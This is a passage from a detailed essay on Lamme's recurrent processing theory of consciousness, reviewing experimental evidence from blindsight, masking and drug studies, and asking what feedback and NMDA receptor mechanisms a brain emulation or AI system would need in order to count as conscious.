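Allen and colleagues also tried to measure phenomenal consciousness without access, by counting trials on which people said they had seen the arrow but got its direction wrong. Early and late pulses did not differ clearly on this measure. But a person who reports seeing an arrow already has access to its presence, and lacks access only to its direction. Allen and colleagues accept that their measure may not capture what defenders of phenomenal consciousness have in mind.

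### Blindsight and vision without V1

Damage to V1 on one side of the brain leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Some of these patients have blindsight, meaning they can point to objects there or guess their features better than chance while insisting that they see nothing. Signals can still reach V5 and other visual areas by routes that bypass V1, some through the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex. Kozuch proposes that these routes carry enough information for a correct guess, but that the loops needed for experience don't form without V1.

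This assumes that blindsight is unconscious, which researchers dispute. Some consider it severely degraded conscious vision in people who have become very reluctant to say that they see (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022, *The nature of blindsight*). One patient was accurate only on trials where she reported at least a faint experience on a graded scale. Others consider it unconscious and cite a patient known as GY, who could respond to the direction of an arrow in his blind field but did no better than chance when asked to give the opposite answer. He couldn't use the information flexibly, as people normally can with what they consciously see. But this is a failure of access, so someone who accepts Lamme's distinction can't infer from this alone that GY experienced nothing.

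Damage to V1 also removes most of the feedforward input to the rest of the visual cortex. The resulting blindness could come from the loss of that input, the loss of feedback, or both.

Some patients have visual experiences despite losing V1. In Riddoch syndrome, people who are otherwise blind in part of the visual field see movement there, especially fast movement, but not shape or colour. In the patient GY, a magnetic pulse to V5 on the damaged side produced no phosphene in the blind field, but pulses to V5 on both sides did. Other patients saw an afterimage of a whole figure, including the half in the blind field, provided the other half fell in the sighted field.

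Kozuch accepts that these cases refute the view that every visual experience involves V1. He proposes that V1 is normally needed to start the recurrent loops, but that other regions can sometimes replace it, such as V2, the thalamus or V5 in the other hemisphere. On this view, visual experience still requires recurrence but doesn't always require V1. He infers the replacement loops from strong anatomical connections and doesn't observe them directly, so the revision would look convenient if he had not also derived a prediction from it. He suggests that also stimulating V5 in the other hemisphere might restore the missing phosphene in Pascual-Leone and Walsh's experiment.

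### Do people see more than they can report?

The best-known argument that local feedback is enough to produce experience began with an experiment by George Sperling in 1960. People saw an array of letters, typically 12, for an instant. They said they had seen all of them but could name only three or four. If a tone sounded just after the letters disappeared to indicate which row to report, they could name most of that row. Since they couldn't know the row in advance, they must have briefly kept information about most of the array.

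Landman and colleagues extended the method in 2003, using rectangles at different angles and a longer delay. A second array followed the first, and people judged whether one rectangle had changed. They did much better when a cue between the two arrays showed which rectangle to judge. Critics replied that people could have grouped the rectangles into a few larger shapes and remembered those.

In *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) used up to 32 rectangles and varied the timing of the cue. They turned all the other rectangles by 90 degrees between the two arrays to discourage grouping.

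| When the cue appeared | Type of memory | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms after the first array disappeared | Iconic | No limit found up to 32 items, when the afterimage was strong |
| 1 second after the first array disappeared | Fragile | More than 10 items beyond those in robust memory |
| 100 ms after the second array appeared | Robust | 4 items |

Iconic memory depended largely on an afterimage in the eye, and a flash of light removed the advantage this gave. Fragile memory lasted at least four seconds and survived the flash, but a new pattern of rectangles in the same places erased it. Sligte and colleagues suggest that continued activity in the visual and temporal cortex maintains fragile memory.

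Grouping does not explain the result. The rotation of the other rectangles inflated the difference between fragile and robust memory by only about 20%. With letters, digits and horoscope symbols, which are hard to combine, fragile memory still held about twice as much as robust memory.

Lamme and the philosopher Ned Block infer that people experience far more than they can access at any one time. On this view, people see all the rectangles, and attention then selects a few for robust memory and report. *General and specific consciousness* summarises Lamme's additional, neural argument. Attention involves increased activity in frontal and parietal regions, whereas masking and anaesthesia act on recurrence, so he assigns that activity to access and recurrence to experience itself.

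Opponents accept that the brain stores details of 15 rectangles but deny that the person experiences them all. The details might be stored unconsciously until a cue directs attention to one rectangle and makes it conscious. Before the cue, each rectangle would be only potentially conscious. The person's impression of having seen them all could still be partly accurate, because she might have experienced an array of tilted rectangles without experiencing the angle of each one.

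Both accounts predict the same answers, because the cue improves performance whether it selects from experiences or from unconscious records. Asking about an item without a cue doesn't distinguish the accounts, because the question directs attention to the item. People's conviction that they saw everything doesn't distinguish them either, because it is itself a report. More precise measurements of capacity therefore can't settle the dispute, although a capacity of only four items under every cue would have removed the main reason for believing in the extra experience.

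Another approach is to question people only after the recording is over. Vandenbroucke and colleagues recorded brain activity while participants who were busy with something else looked at Kanizsa figures. Fahrenfort, who worked on the study, told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the team wanted to challenge the idea that conscious representations require report. The team found signs that the brain had constructed the illusory shape even in people who later failed to report it. But Fahrenfort and colleagues objected in their 2016 paper that the participants might have consciously accessed the figures during the scan and forgotten them before they were questioned.

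### Recurrence without experience

A clear case of local recurrence without experience would refute the sufficiency claim. Critics have looked for one in brain-imaging studies where unseen stimuli activate the visual cortex. Kozuch replies that this activity is much weaker than when people see the stimulus, and infers that the recurrent loops never formed. In an experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, for instance, masked words produced only 19% of the normal activation in the visual areas beyond V1, and 9% in the fusiform cortex, which is involved in recognising words and faces.

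Brain scans don't measure recurrence directly, so weak activation is poor evidence that recurrence was absent. Kozuch's reply is also hard to reconcile with Lamme's account of the attentional blink. Kozuch cites a study in which missed targets produced less visual activity after 180 ms, and suggests that recurrence, and therefore experience, was missing. Lamme thinks that recurrence survives the blink and that people experience the targets they miss. Noorman's results lie between the two, since the blink reduced local processing but left the illusion-specific part intact.

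The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig found a harder case in illusions where a later stimulus changes how people see an earlier one. In one experiment, two bars with a small sideways offset appeared for 30 ms, followed immediately by two bars offset the opposite way. People saw a single, almost aligned pair. Magnetic pulses delivered up to 370 ms after the first pair appeared could change which offset prevailed. Michel and Doerig conclude that the visual cortex held separate representations of both pairs throughout that time, long enough for recurrent processing, and that people consciously saw neither pair as it was.

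Kozuch answers that conflicting signals from the two pairs suppressed each other, so that neither became a stable representation. He adds two conditions to the theory. The loops must carry a representation that is stable, meaning that it survives disturbance, and actionable, meaning that other parts of the cognitive system can use it as a sign of something in the world. His revised theory makes three claims:

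- Basic visual content, such as colour or shape, is conscious if and only if recurrent loops represent it stably and actionably, and in the right way.
- Loops between early and mid-level visual areas are sufficient for such content to be conscious.
- Loops between those areas are also what normally produces it, with exceptions only when something else can sustain recurrence.

The stability condition is reasonable, and researchers could test it by looking for neural signs of stability, such as synchronised firing, in responses to stimuli that people don't see. The actionability condition moves the theory towards its rivals, because a representation that the rest of the system could use but doesn't is very close to what Dehaene calls preconscious. Kozuch, unlike Dehaene, still treats such a representation as already experienced, but whether it is an experience now depends partly on its relation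 to systems outside the loop. An isolated piece of cortex with nothing to use its signals might not meet that condition. The phrase "in the right way" also leaves room for further conditions, though Kozuch says that any addition needs independent motivation.

In *The threshold for conscious report* (2018), van Vugt and colleagues recorded from single neurons in V1, V4 and the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that used eye movements to report whether they had seen a faint spot. Signals from missed spots could fade at several points. Some produced weaker activity within the visual cortex, while others produced a visual response but did not trigger strong, lasting activity in frontal cortex. Frontal neurons also tended to become active when a monkey reported a spot that wasn't there.

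Workspace theorists can point to the frontal activity as the ignition that their theory predicts. Lamme can reply that the activity tracks what the monkey reports, including its false reports. The important trials are those on which the signal got through the visual cortex but the monkey reported nothing. If its visual areas had begun to exchange signals on those trials, Lamme can say that the monkey had an experience without access, as he can for the conspicuous figures that monkeys sometimes missed. The monkey's eye movements can't show whether he is right.

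### What the rival theories count as evidence

Mudrik and colleagues show that the theorists disagree about both where experience begins and what could count as evidence. Dehaene holds that attention is necessary for consciousness and that people experience little at any moment. Stephen Fleming, who represents higher-order theories, considers a perceptual representation unconscious unless a higher-order one accompanies it, though this monitoring can be simple and automatic. Melanie Boly, who represents integrated information theory, agrees with Lamme that experience requires neither attention nor cognition, but she denies that experience is any kind of computation or function.

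Lamme says the theory's main difficulty is that it no longer treats introspection and report as the "gold standard" of evidence. Dehaene says his own theory would be in trouble if people could experience two incompatible contents at once. But demonstrating this seems to require a report of both contents, which would require access.

Higher-order and workspace theories have empirical problems too. Kozuch would expect prefrontal damage to cause a loss of consciousness if this region were essential, but he cites patients in whom it did not. Other philosophers dispute this evidence. Dehaene rejects equating the workspace with the prefrontal cortex because he thinks the workspace is a widely distributed network with many redundant parts.

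In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a collaboration that included supporters of competing theories, published a test of the workspace theory and integrated information theory. The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for different lengths of time. Activity in the visual cortex carried information about what people saw and, in some areas, lasted as long as the picture did. Frontal cortex carried only some of this information, and it mostly lacked the burst of activity that workspace theorists had predicted when a picture disappeared. The consortium also didn't find the lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex that integrated information theorists had predicted.

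These results mildly support Lamme's theory. Lasting activity in visual areas would be expected if experience depends on those areas, and the missing frontal burst is a problem for a rival theory. But the pictures were clearly visible, so the experiment did not compare seen with unseen stimuli or local recurrence with widespread recurrence. The lasting activity may not have been recurrent. The missing synchrony could also count against Lamme's theory if recurrence has to continue for as long as an experience does, but the theory makes no firm prediction about this.

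### How strong is the case for each claim?

The claim that feedback is necessary for experience has moderately good support. Masking, magnetic stimulation and anaesthesia disrupt vision in different ways, but with each of them, the loss of late visual activity tends to accompany the loss of reported experience. The phosphene experiment is especially valuable because the activity starts above V1. But all these methods affect more than feedback, and researchers have silenced only the feedback axons in monkeys, not yet in people. The evidence also concerns ordinary vision in intact brains. It is stronger evidence that experience requires recurrence somewhere in the visual system than that it requires any particular loop.

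The evidence that local feedback is sufficient for experience is much weaker. Experiments show that the visual cortex can organise a scene, and retain much of it for several seconds, without the person reporting it, but not that the person experiences what goes unreported. Lamme's argument from the undisputed cases of seeing and not seeing doesn't establish this either, because local recurrence and access are nearly always present or absent together in those cases, and the workspace theory fits them about as well.

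## What kind of feedback does the theory require?

Even if Lamme is right that recurrent processing is both necessary and sufficient for experience, someone who wanted to build an emulation with experiences, or to avoid building one, would still not know what to copy. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* gives the theory in its most literal form, in which a system is phenomenally conscious if it feeds information from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, and unconscious if it doesn't. Many systems do this, including some very small ones.

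### The problem of small networks

Lamme raised this problem himself in 2018, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*. Two neurons that send signals to each other are enough to show the difference between feedforward and recurrent processing. Neuron A makes neuron B fire, which is a one-step feedforward sweep. B's signal then returns to A and changes what A does next. Adding a third neuron, C, distinguishes local recurrence, which involves only A and B, from global recurrence, which also involves C, so a circuit of three cells can have all four of Lamme's stages.

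Lamme thinks rival theories have the same problem. A small network can have attention if it receives one extra input from a second group of neurons. Modellers can reproduce feature binding, working memory and even metacognition with a few mechanisms or a few lines of code. Versions of these functions occur throughout the animal kingdom, and Lamme adds that plants may have them too.

The essay goes further and asks why an electron and its position shouldn't count as a neuron and its activity. A defender of the theory might reply that a neuron's firing carries information about something, while an electron's position usually doesn't. But this doesn't help with the pair of neurons, whose firing might well carry information about, say, a touch on the skin.

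The difficulty also arises in real brains. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out that recurrent processing is everywhere in the brain, including in circuits that researchers don't associate with consciousness.

One response is to accept that very small circuits have experiences, whatever the moral consequences. Lamme, in *The Crack of Dawn* (2015), allows that a digital camera might see but be unable to tell anyone, though he thinks the evidence suggests otherwise. The other response is to say that the theory leaves out something experience requires.

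Closer to Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory* quotes Ned Block's simpler reply that theories of this type don't treat recurrent activity as sufficient by itself. Kozuch likewise defines the theory so that local loops are sufficient only "if certain background conditions obtain". So even if local loops produce consciousness in human cortex, it doesn't follow that they would in two neurons in a dish. But a healthy human brain meets countless conditions, and the definition doesn't specify which ones matter. They might include wakefulness, a working brainstem or living tissue, so someone building an emulation can't tell from the definition what it needs besides local loops.

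### What might be missing?

Lamme's 2020 proposal about perceptual organisation would add one requirement, that the loops work out afresh for each new scene which features belong together. Many visual neurons respond only to lines with a particular slant and direction of movement, but *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* classes such pairings, which survive anaesthesia and masking, as hardwired.

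This requirement would exclude the pair of neurons and loops that only sustain activity or increase or decrease it. It would also exclude an emulation of visual cortex that had all the right feedback connections but never produced figure-ground modulation, perhaps because the modellers set the connection strengths wrongly.

It does much less to exclude small computer programs. Lamme lists integration and feature binding among the functions that modellers can reproduce in a few lines of code. A short program that used a loop to sort slanted lines into a square and a background would seem to qualify. Lamme could require richer organisation, in which colour, shape, depth and motion all belong to one object, but he gives no minimum.

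*The Crack of Dawn* proposes instead that conscious representations depend on recurrent processing that extends far enough through space and time. For a V1 neuron to signal whether its patch of the image lies on the textured square or the background, information has to travel about 20 millimetres across the visual cortex, through repeated exchanges over horizontal and feedback connections. The brain can recognise a face in a single feedforward sweep of 100 milliseconds or less, even though that task seems more sophisticated. Lamme suspects that a visual function requires consciousness when signals must travel far through the brain in many steps, which takes a long time.

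Some of his evidence comes from continuous flash suppression, which Faivre and Koch (2014) used to test how unseen moving stimuli affected people's perception of later, visible ones. The brain combined the unseen movement over intervals of about 100 ms, but not over 400 ms or more. Other evidence comes from a comparison by King and colleagues (2013) of brain-injured patients in a vegetative state with those who were minimally conscious, meaning they showed some signs of awareness. The amount of information shared between EEG signals at least 10 centimetres apart distinguished the two groups, almost regardless of brain region.

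Lamme concludes that consciousness is present whenever neurons share information over 10 cm or more. The patient data only weakly support a theory of local loops, because connections of 10 cm can easily reach frontal cortex, as the workspace theory would predict. 10 cm also couldn't be the minimum for experience in general, since a mouse's brain is less than 2 cm long and Lamme allows, in a 2025 summary of the theory, that even insects might share the basic mechanisms of experience.

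Recurrent processing theory does not specify how extensive the feedback must be. There could still be a sharp boundary between sufficient and insufficient feedback, since recurrent interactions are strongly nonlinear and may switch abruptly from one state to another. A suitable minimum would exclude a loop between two neighbouring neurons and any loop that settles almost at once. It is less clear how to apply this minimum to an emulation, because simulated brain areas have no physical distance between them. If distance matters only because it requires more exchanges between neurons, an emulation can reproduce those exchanges. But if physical distance or duration matters in itself, whether the emulation has experiences could depend on the size and speed of the computer.

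Lamme has also written repeatedly about synaptic plasticity, the capacity of synapses to change with use. In 2006 he argued that recurrence makes connected neurons active together, which is when synapses change. *The Crack of Dawn* adds a reason why experience and learning might go together. The visual system solves most problems with fast unconscious mechanisms, and needs conscious vision only when these fail and it must work out something relatively new. One function of conscious vision may be to let the system learn from such cases.

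A plasticity requirement would exclude any emulation whose builders measured the strengths of the synapses once and then froze them. But small circuits can learn too. A very simple learning rule strengthens a synapse in proportion to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it:

Δw = η · x · y

Here w is the strength of the synapse, x and y are the two neurons' activities, and η sets the speed of learning. Two reciprocally connected neurons can follow this rule.

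It would also be strange if an experience depended on a change that comes after it. If a drug kept a woman's synapses from changing while she looked at a painting, she might not remember it later, but it wouldn't follow that she had seen nothing. Lamme could answer that experience requires the processes that start the change, even if no lasting change results. An emulation would then have to reproduce those processes, which in the cortex often involve NMDA receptors.

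Requiring all of these would set a much higher bar for an emulation, but Lamme has not adopted them as a set. In Mudrik and colleagues, he lists perceptual organisation, integration and inference as the theory's key computational features. He mentions perceptual learning and NMDA receptors only as possibilities, and sets no minimum extent. Other researchers apply the theory without any of these additions. *Conscious birds*, for example, looks for feedforward and feedback connections along the sensory pathways, with links to frontal and parietal structures, and for two-way signalling between the connected neurons during perception. These criteria are reasonable for an animal that already has a complex brain, but they don't solve the problem of small networks.

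### Three readings of the theory

There is also the question of what it takes for an emulation to contain a loop at all. Take a very simple model with one lower visual area and one higher area. Their activities at step t are L(t) and H(t), and the input from the eyes is I(t). The computer applies two rules over and over:

L(t+1) = F(I(t), H(t))

H(t+1) = G(L(t))

The higher area's activity (H) depends on what the lower area (L) was doing one step earlier, and affects what the lower area does next. The calculation therefore contains feedback, but the hardware may not contain a matching loop. On an ordinary computer, a processor fetches the numbers for L and H from memory, applies the rules and writes back the results. The memory cells that hold H don't act directly on the cells that hold L the way neurons in one cortical area act on neurons in another. The rules also don't include receptors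 or synapses that change.

Three readings of the theory give different answers about such a model:

- On the **functional reading**, any system that computes with the right kind of recurrence satisfies the theory. The feedback in the two rules could be enough, if the model did the right things with it.
- On the **causal-structure reading**, the physical parts of the system must themselves act on one another in loops. The same program could satisfy the theory on one machine and fail to satisfy it on another.
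- On the **biological reading**, recurrence counts only with certain neural mechanisms, such as NMDA-dependent plasticity. The two rules leave these out, so the model would not qualify on any machine.

Lamme calls himself a functionalist, but that doesn't commit him to the first reading, because functionalism is a broad view. As Chandaria and colleagues explain, it defines a mental state by the role it plays in a system, much as anything that pumps blood can serve as a heart. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that these roles consist in processing information. A functionalist could instead hold that the role of pain includes its effects on hormones, which a calculation alone doesn't have. Lamme also qualifies his functionalism with the phrase "with structural implementation", which could suggest the causal-structure reading or merely describe how brains happen to implement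 these roles.

His emphasis on perceptual organisation allows an even looser interpretation. If recurrence is only the brain's usual way of organising a scene, a feedforward system that organised scenes equally well would also have experiences. This interpretation drops the claim that recurrence is necessary, which the functional reading keeps by requiring recurrence in the computation.

Other researchers disagree about where the theory belongs. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018), in *The Unfolding Argument*, list it among theories in which recurrent processing is a key feature. In a longer 2019 version, Doerig and colleagues class it with integrated information theory as a causal-structure theory. They object to all such theories, arguing that a network without loops can produce the same outputs as one with them.

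Chandaria and colleagues (September 2026) sort theories by the level of organisation that each treats as critical for consciousness: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. They call Lamme's recurrent processing theory computational functionalist, which places it at the level of computation rather than intrinsic causal structure.

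This disagreement is partly about what the word "computation" covers. Chandaria and colleagues include the "causal topology" of information processing, meaning the pattern of influences among its steps. In a brain, the steps of the computation correspond to physical interactions between neurons, so the two classifications lead to the same conclusion. They can lead to different conclusions about software, because a programmer can keep the loop in the calculation without building a matching loop in the hardware.

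The experiments on vision also don't settle which kind of feedback the theory requires, because the computation, the physical loops and the chemistry nearly always occur together in the monkeys, mice and people studied. Silencing a higher visual area, for instance, disturbs all three. Building a successful model wouldn't settle the question either. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* argues that implementing recurrence in an artificial system doesn't by itself establish that the system feels anything.

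### How researchers apply the theory to AI

Researchers who assess artificial systems must make this choice because they need to know what to look for. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived indicator properties from several theories of consciousness. These are features that make a system a better candidate for consciousness but don't prove that it is conscious. Two of the indicators come from Lamme's theory.

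The first is algorithmic recurrence in the modules that process the system's input. Recurrence is algorithmic if the loop is in the steps of the computation, as in the two rules above, whatever the layout of the hardware. The second is that these modules produce organised, integrated perceptual representations. Given a picture, the system would have to represent which colour belongs to which object and how the objects are arranged, as well as the colours and shapes.

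A system can have recurrent processing without organizing what it sees into objects, and the reverse is also possible. A program might feed its results back through a loop only to classify textures, while a feedforward network might correctly divide a picture into objects. An emulation of visual cortex with working figure-ground modulation would plausibly do both, even on an ordinary computer.

That conclusion, however, assumes computational functionalism, which Butlin and colleagues adopted as a working hypothesis. Their indicators therefore presuppose something like the functional reading and can't be evidence for it. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), a later paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by many of the same researchers, argues that indicators can help people decide how confident to be that a particular system is conscious. It says the method can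 make progress because some influential theories, notably computational functionalist ones, have testable implications for AI. Someone who prefers the causal-structure or biological reading could accept the general method and still find the two indicators too lenient.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model that combines 13 perspectives on consciousness, called stances, instead of committing to a single theory. The research organisation Rethink Priorities published the model in January 2026. Its inputs are estimates of how likely a system is to have each of a long list of observable properties. Experts supplied these estimates for large language models and chickens, while Shiller and colleagues supplied their own for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The model uses the estimates to infer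 whether the system has broader features, such as recurrence, and then how likely it is to be conscious according to each stance.

Two of the stances are versions of Lamme's theory. On the "pure" stance, recurrence is almost all that matters, regardless of what information the loops carry or how sophisticated the system is. The "perceptual" stance associates consciousness with loops that refine and stabilise perceptual representations. It gives strong weight to recurrence and integration, and moderate weight to biological similarity.

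In their main results, Shiller and colleagues start from a one-in-six probability that a system is conscious, a figure they chose mainly for illustration. On the pure stance, confirming that a system has recurrence multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 45, which would raise the probability to 90% if nothing else changed. Confirming that recurrence is absent would lower it to about 2%. In practice, the model has to infer recurrence from imperfect indicators. Even humans reach only 60% on the pure stance, their lowest score on any of the 13 stances, and Shiller and colleagues attribute such low scores mostly to a lack of good indicators.

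The same evidence about the large language models of 2024 raised the probability that they were conscious under the pure stance on recurrent processing theory but lowered it under the perceptual stance. Even under the pure stance, when Shiller and colleagues started from a probability of one half, the evidence raised or lowered it depending on how much weight their model gave that starting estimate.

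Neither stance separates questions about an emulation's information processing from questions about its hardware, though this distinction matters most for an emulation. The model defines recurrence as feedback to earlier processing stages, which could be stages of a program or physical parts of a machine. Its definition of biological similarity covers both physical structure and information-processing architecture, but an emulated visual cortex could closely resemble a brain in its architecture and be nothing like one physically. Because the model treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, a lack of biological similarity would lower the score on the perceptual stance without ruling out experience. On the biological reading, the lack of a required mechanism would rule out experience.

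The biological reading has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, which the table uses, a detailed simulation of the required mechanisms is enough. In the stronger version, only the real chemistry counts, so no software emulation could qualify.

| Reading | What the emulation must keep | What its builders may change |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Recurrence in the computation, of the kind that organises perception | The hardware, the chemistry and any biological detail that doesn't affect this computation |
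| Causal-structure | Physical parts that act on one another in the required loops | The material of the parts and their chemistry |
| Biological | Recurrence together with the required neural mechanisms, such as NMDA-dependent plasticity | Biological details that these mechanisms don't depend on |

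## Must an emulation copy NMDA receptors?

On the biological reading, an emulation needs certain neural mechanisms as well as the right feedback loops. The usual candidate is the NMDA receptor, a protein found at synapses. The receptor also matters if this reading is wrong, because it carries electrical signals as well as helping synapses to change. There is evidence that feedback in the visual cortex depends on it, so leaving it out might weaken the loops.

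### Two receptors for one transmitter

When a spike reaches an excitatory synapse in the cortex, the axon releases the chemical glutamate, which binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. The receptors open channels that let charged particles in. This depolarises the neuron, or raises its voltage, which brings it closer to firing. Most of these synapses have two main kinds of glutamate receptor, AMPA and NMDA.

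Roth and van Rossum (2009), in *Modeling Synapses*, give a decay time (the time a current takes to fall to 37% of its starting value) of 1.7 ms for AMPA currents in one type of cortical neuron and 26 ms for NMDA currents in another. Lamme and Roelfsema estimate that a signal needs at least 20 ms to travel up to the next visual area and back. After 20 ms, the AMPA current from the first spike has gone, but nearly half of the NMDA current remains.

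NMDA receptors also depend on the neuron's voltage. At rest, a magnesium ion blocks nearly every NMDA channel, so glutamate has little effect on the neuron through these receptors. Depolarisation drives the magnesium out. The standard formula for the fraction of channels that are free of magnesium is:

u(V) = 1 / (1 + ([Mg]/3.57) · exp(−0.062 V))

Here V is the neuron's voltage in millivolts and [Mg] is the concentration of magnesium outside the cell, usually 1 millimolar. At a resting voltage of −70 mV, the exponential is about 76.7. Dividing by 3.57 gives 21.5, so u is 1/22.5, or about 4%. At −20 mV, the exponential falls to 3.46, and u is about 51%.

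The current rises less steeply than u because it also depends on how far the voltage is from 0 mV, where both kinds of current stop. Multiplying u by that distance gives the following values for a fixed amount of glutamate.

| Voltage | Channels free of magnesium | NMDA current, relative to −70 mV | AMPA current, relative to −70 mV |
|---|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| −50 mV | 14% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
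| −40 mV | 23% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| −20 mV | 51% | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose two V1 neurons receive the same feedback from a higher area. One is responding to a line in its patch of the image, and AMPA currents have raised it to −50 mV. The other has no stimulus and rests at −70 mV. The feedback produces more than twice as much NMDA current in the first neuron, and the extra depolarisation unblocks more channels. That neuron is also close to firing, so the current adds spikes, while the second can receive some current without firing. Feedback through NMDA receptors therefore amplifies neurons that the stimulus already drives and hardly activates the rest. A higher area could mark part of the image as belonging to a figure without making V1 neurons respond to lines that aren't there.

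Feedback tends to act through NMDA receptors, but not always. In Schnabel's mice, some figure-related activity appeared in V1 neurons whose patch of the visual field contained only plain grey. Perhaps the feedback reached them partly through AMPA receptors.

The formula also simplifies by assuming that magnesium leaves the channel instantly. Vargas-Caballero and Robinson (2004), in *Fast and Slow Voltage-Dependent Dynamics of Magnesium Block in the NMDA Receptor*, measured the unblocking in neurons from rat cortex. After a large depolarisation, about half of the current appeared within about 1 ms, and the rest took 10 to 15 ms at room temperature. NMDA receptors therefore contribute nothing to the rising phase of a spike and, as the voltage falls, pass much more current than the formula predicts. An emulation might need a better formula to get spike timing right, especially in rapid bursts.

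### Blocking the receptors in monkeys

Self, Roelfsema and colleagues, including Lamme, tested whether AMPA and NMDA receptors do different jobs (*Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1*, 2012). They applied drugs to V1 and measured figure-ground modulation, the extra late firing in response to a figure compared with the background. A drug that blocks AMPA receptors strongly reduced the response to signals from the eyes but had no effect on the modulation. Two drugs that block NMDA receptors, APV and ifenprodil, reduced the modulation. APV also slightly lowered the overall visual response, whereas ifenprodil raised it, so the modulation didn't weaken simply because the neurons were firing less.

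This is good evidence that the late signal depends on NMDA receptors in V1, but it doesn't show which synapses are responsible. The drugs spread to all the synapses near the injection, including those between neighbouring V1 neurons. The drugs may therefore have stopped local circuits from amplifying feedback that had arrived through other receptors.

The AMPA result is a little surprising. If NMDA receptors mainly amplify neurons that AMPA currents have depolarised, weakening those currents should weaken the amplification. The drug may have left enough AMPA current to unblock the NMDA channels.

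Attentional feedback seems to work differently. Herrero, Gieselmann and colleagues (2013), in *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1*, recorded from V1 while two monkeys watched for a slight change in contrast. Neurons fired more when a cue directed the monkey's attention to their receptive field than when it directed attention elsewhere. APV lowered firing overall, but attention still increased it by about the same proportion. The same group had earlier found that this increase depends on acetylcholine, a different transmitter.

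APV did remove another effect of attention. Attention normally makes a neuron's firing less variable from trial to trial and reduces the random fluctuations that neurons share, but it did neither when NMDA receptors were blocked. The monkeys also responded more slowly when they attended to the part of the image that the affected neurons covered, although the drug had reached only a tiny volume of cortex.

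Herrero and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from the figure-ground result. First, Self's team injected the drugs at one depth in the cortex, so the change may have spread to neurons at other depths, whereas Herrero's team released them within 40 micrometres of the recorded neuron. Second, attention and figure-ground perception may use different feedback connections. If they do, an emulation without NMDA receptors could reproduce attention's effect on firing rates and still fail to separate figures from their background. On Lamme's view, that failure would be more serious than losing attention's effect, because he ties experience to perceptual organisation rather than to attention.

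### Drug studies in people

The figure-ground experiment on monkeys affected only a small part of V1 and used conspicuous figures, and the monkeys' behaviour didn't change. Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2013), in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception*, therefore looked for an effect on perception in people. They used ketamine, an anaesthetic that blocks NMDA receptors, at a dose too low to cause anaesthesia. Sixteen people identified a letter at the centre of a screen and judged whether three slanted lines among many horizontal ones formed a row or a column. A mask followed 66 to 467 ms later.

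Ketamine made people worse at both tasks, but more so at the one with slanted lines. The impairment was no greater when the mask came sooner and made the task harder, and it wasn't related to how sedated people felt. Even so, all the participants could tell which session they had received ketamine in, and two-thirds reported side effects such as less sharp vision, dizziness and confusion. Ketamine might also have made it harder to do two tasks at once.

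Results with other drugs make the role of NMDA receptors less clear. Meuwese and colleagues cite an earlier masking experiment in which dextromethorphan, another NMDA blocker, had no effect. Lorazepam, which strengthens inhibition through a different receptor, impaired figure detection and disturbed late brain activity more than early activity. Evidently, disturbing the balance between excitation and inhibition can disrupt the loops without blocking NMDA receptors.

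Brain recordings give some further support. In *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Distorts Object Recognition* (2016), van Loon and colleagues used brain scans to show that ketamine distorted how the early visual cortex represents objects, which they attribute to reduced feedback. In *Predictive feedback, early sensory representations and fast responses to predicted stimuli*, Afrasiabi, Austerweil and Casey report that low-dose ketamine disrupted EEG signs of predictive feedback but another sedative, dexmedetomidine, did not, so sedation alone is unlikely to explain that result.

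In *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) object that the studies of texture and object perception did not clearly separate feedforward from recurrent processing. They used memantine, an NMDA blocker with milder side effects, and the EEG method from their comparison of masking with the attentional blink. They treated the EEG signal for contrast as a marker of feedforward processing, the signal for aligned lines (collinearity) as a marker of horizontal connections, and the signal for the illusory Kanizsa triangle as a marker of feedback. Each participant took memantine in one session and a placebo in another, without knowing which was which.

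The researchers expected memantine to weaken the signal of the triangle. Instead, the classifier detected the triangle more accurately after memantine in the first experiment, which had 29 participants. Its accuracy for contrast and collinearity didn't change. Only the triangle had mattered to the participants' task, so a second experiment, with 27 new people, made each of the three features relevant in turn. The classifier's accuracy again improved for the triangle. Contrast was still unaffected, and collinearity showed only a weak effect. The participants did not become better at detecting the triangle in either experiment.

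Noorman and colleagues suggest that memantine may have strengthened the signal because of which NMDA receptors it reaches. It acts strongly on receptors that lie outside the synapses of inhibitory neurons. This may raise the level of acetylcholine, which in monkeys makes neurons fire more, and less variably. Less variable brain activity is easier to classify. Memantine also acts on receptors for other transmitters, including acetylcholine itself. The researchers call their explanation speculative. APV and ifenprodil had opposite effects on overall activity, which shows that NMDA blockers can differ, but both weakened the figure signal.

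Perception may not have improved because participants already detected unmasked triangles almost perfectly in the second experiment, which left little room for improvement. The effect may also have been too small to alter behaviour, or the stronger EEG signal may have had no function. The signal was significantly stronger only for unmasked triangles that participants were attending to, but direct tests did not establish that attention made the difference.

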